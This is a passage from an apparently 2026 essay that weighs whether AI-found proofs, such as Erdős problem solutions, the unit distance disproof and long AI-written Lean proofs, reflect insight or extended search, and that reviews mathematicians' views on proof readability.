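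The two judgements are compatible because one is about the argument and the other about the text. A reader who judged the model's insight by the quality of its written solution would have underrated that insight. But the version people now admire is partly the work of human editors, so its clarity isn't evidence about the model. Its main argument is also short, about a page in the paper, partly because it relies on an estimate proved several pages earlier, which in turn relies on a standard theorem about primes.

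The search was short compared with 60 years of human effort, but long compared with the traces that models write for competition problems. ChatGPT displays the time but not the number of tokens. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation comes to between 1 million and 20 million tokens. At that rate, 80 minutes would come to between about 0.4 million and 9 million. Even the low end is more than 20 times the length of the average trace that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for AIME and HMMT problems. The estimate is for a later model, so it may be quite wrong for GPT-5.4 Pro.

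Two people in the online discussion posted reruns that took 17 and 20 minutes. The faster one used GPT-5.5 Pro and stated the same result, but nobody in the discussion checked either proof. If both proofs are correct and use the same idea, the reruns reached an equally elegant proof with a search several times shorter.

Luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the proof, since Arb Research reportedly ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times and got a proof eight times. The model may still have learned the opening from related mathematics. The formula behind the walk was well known in neighbouring fields, though its use on this problem was new.

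### What else the idea could do

A good test of an insight is whether it works on other problems. Within about a month, the same method had given several further results:

| Result | Status before | Part played by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A "dense" enough set of numbers contains a long chain in which each number divides the next (Erdős problem 1217) | Open since 1966 | GPT-5.4 Pro found a proof on its own |
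| No primitive set scores higher than the primes (Erdős problem 164) | Proved by Lichtman; the new proof is shorter | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted; people supplied the walk and suggested two key estimates |
| No primitive set of even numbers scores higher than {2} alone | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |
| If only odd primes are allowed, and each member needs at least k prime factors, the numbers with exactly k score highest | Open | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted |

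Alexeev and colleagues also describe the method's limits. For one classical inequality, it gives the right rate of growth but not the best constant. It doesn't seem to help with a version of the problem for real numbers that are only approximately primitive, because there is no obvious equivalent of moving from a number to its divisors. Knowing these limits is part of understanding the idea, just as someone who understands the chessboard colouring knows which boards it can't settle.

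These results are strong evidence that the idea was valuable. They are weaker evidence about how well the model understood it, because people chose most of the new problems and contributed to several of the proofs.

### A short proof with few new ideas

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and a cycle is a route along the lines that returns to its start. The conjecture says that any graph has a collection of cycles that uses every line exactly twice, provided that no single line is the only connection between two parts of the graph. For example, four points that are all joined to one another have six lines and form four triangles, and each line belongs to exactly two triangles.

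Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, said in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that the proof is surprisingly short. But OpenAI set the search up to be long. Its prompt allowed up to 64 agents to work in parallel and told the model to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. If all 64 agents had worked for eight hours, they would have done 512 hours of reasoning. The prompt sets only a minimum time and a maximum number of agents, so the actual total can't be calculated from it.

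According to Scientific American, the proof needed few new ideas and mostly combined and extended methods people had already tried. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects more cases like this, in which a problem with a reputation for being hard turns out to have an easy solution. Experts may spend less time on such a problem because of its reputation. The proof's shortness is then better evidence about the problem than about how the model solved it.

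### An elegant construction after hundreds of pages

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. With nine points, a straight row gives 8 pairs and a 3 × 3 grid gives 12. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that the number could never grow much faster than n, and that finely spaced grids were about as good as possible. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this. The model used algebraic number theory to build a highly symmetrical grid in a higher-dimensional space, then projected it onto the plane.

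Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning and calculation to find a method that experts called "clever" and "elegant". This is evidence against a close link between elegance and a short search. However, outside experts saw only an edited version of the reasoning, so they couldn't tell how much of it was abandoned approaches, checking or the construction itself.

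Those experts explained the success in different ways. Jacob Tsimerman, then at the University of Toronto, emphasised that AI models can spend longer on difficult and unpromising routes without being overwhelmed. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that belief in the conjecture had held people back. Wood said that the experts who studied the model's answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Daniel Litt, also at Toronto, thought the model had been somewhat lucky to find a problem where experts had missed a fairly simple approach. Arul Shankar, another Toronto mathematician, saw more originality. Physics World quotes Shankar as saying that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

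Only Shankar's account credits the model with much insight. But the others don't rule it out, since a model can need persistence before it sees what makes the problem tractable. The idea also proved useful elsewhere. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of sets of numbers.

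### The search that nobody publishes

In October 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that these took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation per problem. OpenAI published the prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of them. For the other 362, readers can measure the length of each proof but have only the overall average for the length of the search.

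The average also leaves out the failures. The model attempted about 4,000 problems. If it spent as long, on average, on each problem it failed to solve as on each one it solved, it used about 32 hours per success. In comments about Erdős problem 1196 quoted by heise online, Tao similarly warned that people run these models on the problems thousands of times and report only the successes.

If a model tries thousands of problems for a few hours each, the ones it solves will tend to be those with a solution it can reach in a few hours. This selection affects what we can conclude from a collection of short, successful searches, even though each search was in fact short.

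### Formal proofs and compression debt

Many AI systems also write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These proofs are often very long. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes an extreme case from November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The formal proof had 17 million lines.

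A December 2026 paper compares the lengths of formal proofs by people and by OpenAI's agents. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026) summarises it, but an AI writes Barlark's articles, so the details need some caution. The paper measures what it calls compression debt, which is how much of a proof the author writes out in full instead of splitting it into named lemmas that later proofs can use.

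Suppose three theorems depend on the same fact, which takes 40 lines to prove. Proving it once as a lemma and citing it in one line per theorem takes 43 lines in total, while repeating the argument inside each proof takes 120. Anyone who later needs the fact can also cite the lemma in one line, instead of having to find the argument inside another proof and copy it.

The paper uses 156,127 theorems from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. It compares 192 main theorems proved by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with Mathlib as a whole. The agents' proofs were roughly 20 times as long as human proofs of statements of similar length, and had far more compression debt. Both people and agents were less likely to build on theorems with high debt. Ordinary maintenance shortened human proofs by only a few percent over several years, so it is unlikely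 to close the gap.

The comparison controls for statement length, but that is a weak control for difficulty, because a theorem can be short to state and very hard to prove, as Fermat's Last Theorem was. If the agents' theorems were harder, some of the extra length would be unavoidable.

*Compression is all you need* (2026) treats a long proof of a short statement as a possible sign that a theorem is interesting. It scores a theorem by dividing the length of its proof by the length of its statement, with both written using the library's existing definitions and lemmas. In Mathlib, deep theorems of algebraic geometry and category theory score highly. But padding a proof to 20 times its length would also multiply its score by 20. The paper suggests that a better measure would also consider how useful a theorem is for proving others, and the agents' proofs seem to do badly on that criterion.

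### Where the extra length comes from

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, examined 96 projects chosen at random from OpenAI's library. Aryal measured the complete formal proofs that Lean produces by expanding the commands an author types, partly to find how much of the possible saving from reusing repeated parts each proof achieved. If proving every repeated part only once would save 1,000 steps, and the author's lemmas save 310, the proof realises 31% of the available compression.

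| Measure | OpenAI's proofs | Mathlib |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available compression realised | 31% | 73% |
| The same, in proofs without automated commands | 55% | 86% |
| Proofs that would be shorter without their intermediate claims | 40% | 13% |

An intermediate claim saves space when a proof uses it several times. When a proof uses it only once, stating it separately makes the proof longer but may still help a reader follow the argument, so the last row isn't purely a count of bad writing.

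Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs are longer mainly because they use more automated commands, which Lean expands into many small steps. Without those commands, the proofs are no more compressible than Mathlib's. A simple argument may therefore produce a long formal proof when automation fills in the details, so length is poor evidence that the model lacked an idea.

In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) compared whole libraries. They counted inline claims (facts proved inside a longer proof, where no other proof can use them), private declarations (which other files can't use), and theorems with at least three explicit arguments (which take more work to apply). Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review, is a useful comparison because those proofs also aim at single results.

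| Measure | Three human-written libraries | Four AI-generated libraries | Mathlib's one-off proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 3.22 | 0.89 |
| Private declarations | 1 to 4% | 14 to 37% | 3.3% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23 to 31% | 44 to 54% | 19% |

People's one-off proofs contain a similar number of inline claims to AI-generated ones. Some of the difference between Mathlib and AI-written proofs therefore comes from their purpose, because someone who only wants to prove one theorem has little reason to turn each step into a reusable lemma. Purpose doesn't explain the differences in the other two rows.

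The median proof was 22 to 49 tokens long in the AI-generated libraries and 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. This gap is much smaller than a factor of 20, probably in part because the medians include every small theorem in a library and not just the main results.

### Making a proof short afterwards

A short proof can also come from editing. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten Lean proofs that other models had written. Training rewarded the model for the percentage by which it shortened a proof, as long as Lean still accepted the result. To shorten a proof further, the system generates many candidates, keeps the shortest valid one, and repeats the process on that proof.

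On miniF2F, a collection of formal competition problems, this reduced the average proof length from 334 tokens to 75. On PutnamBench, which has harder problems from a university competition, it reduced the average from 1,468 to 811. One proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76. Someone who saw only the final version might think the prover had noticed an easy solution.

The short proofs also needed a lot of search. The program tried 64 candidates in each of six rounds and 1,024 in each of two more, or 2,432 candidates per proof, after the original prover had done its own search. The shortest version isn't always the most illuminating, because one powerful automated command can replace a series of steps that a person could have followed.

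AI agents working on their own may not do this kind of editing. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, replayed the histories of nine human Lean projects and, at each point, asked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to take the next step. People removed 4,913 definitions, while the three agents removed 408, 618 and 57. The median edit to a definition was 20 characters for people and 84 to 150 for the agents.

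The agents mostly filled gaps that the authors had explicitly marked. That is a reasonable response to such a vague instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that they can't simplify a proof when asked. But it does suggest why their libraries grow long. Proofs get shorter when someone goes back to merge and delete things, which the agents seldom did without being told.

### Insight in the finder and understanding for the reader

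Much of the disagreement among mathematicians is about whether a proof gives people insight. This is separate from whether a model had an insight, which depends on how it found the proof.

Quanta Magazine reports that Timothy Gowers of Cambridge said he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the unit distance result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Gowers observed that models had solved almost all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples, though they could also prove difficult theorems.

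This pattern does not necessarily suggest search more than insight, although one way to find a counterexample is to try many objects until one works. Gowers shows that it is hard even to say what counts as a counterexample. Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. We could restate this as the existence of a number N beyond which there are no exceptions and say that Vinogradov "found" such an N, but his proof was a general argument about all large odd numbers, and nobody would call it a search for N. The unit distance result is a counterexample in the ordinary sense, but it depended on a theoretical construction that trying random arrangements of points would never have produced. The pattern may also have been temporary. Of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, Leech and colleagues count only 78 as counterexamples.

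Other mathematicians care more about what a proof gives its readers. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, not just answers, and that results are hard to use without understanding because people don't know which questions to ask. Bessis (2026) takes a similar view in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quoting the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics was "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

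DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go furthest, arguing in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only when people have read, criticised and generalised it. On this view, releasing hundreds of dense proofs at once does harm, because there are too few people to read them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is more optimistic about the same release. He believes that the papers contain clever new ideas, and that mathematicians could do many new things with these ideas once they understood them.

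Aaronson's position allows for an insight that no person has yet shared, and Erdős problem 1196 is an example. The main idea was already in GPT-5.4 Pro's output, which Lichtman found very hard to read. Experts rewrote the output within weeks, after which the idea became useful to others and led to new mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton are right that this takes human attention, and nobody has given that much attention to most of the October papers.

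People, like AI, can write mathematics badly too. In a February discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Andrew Yang asked what value a complete proof has if it is unreadable and impossible to maintain. Kevin Buzzard replied that people had also proved great theorems in terribly written papers.

Rewriting can also improve the argument itself. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and solves Erdős problems in his spare time, told Quanta Magazine that the ideas in many of his recent papers came from AI. He works through each idea until he understands it, then simplifies and generalises it. He says his final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. In such cases, much of the elegance comes from the person who rewrote the proof, though the original insight may have come from the model.
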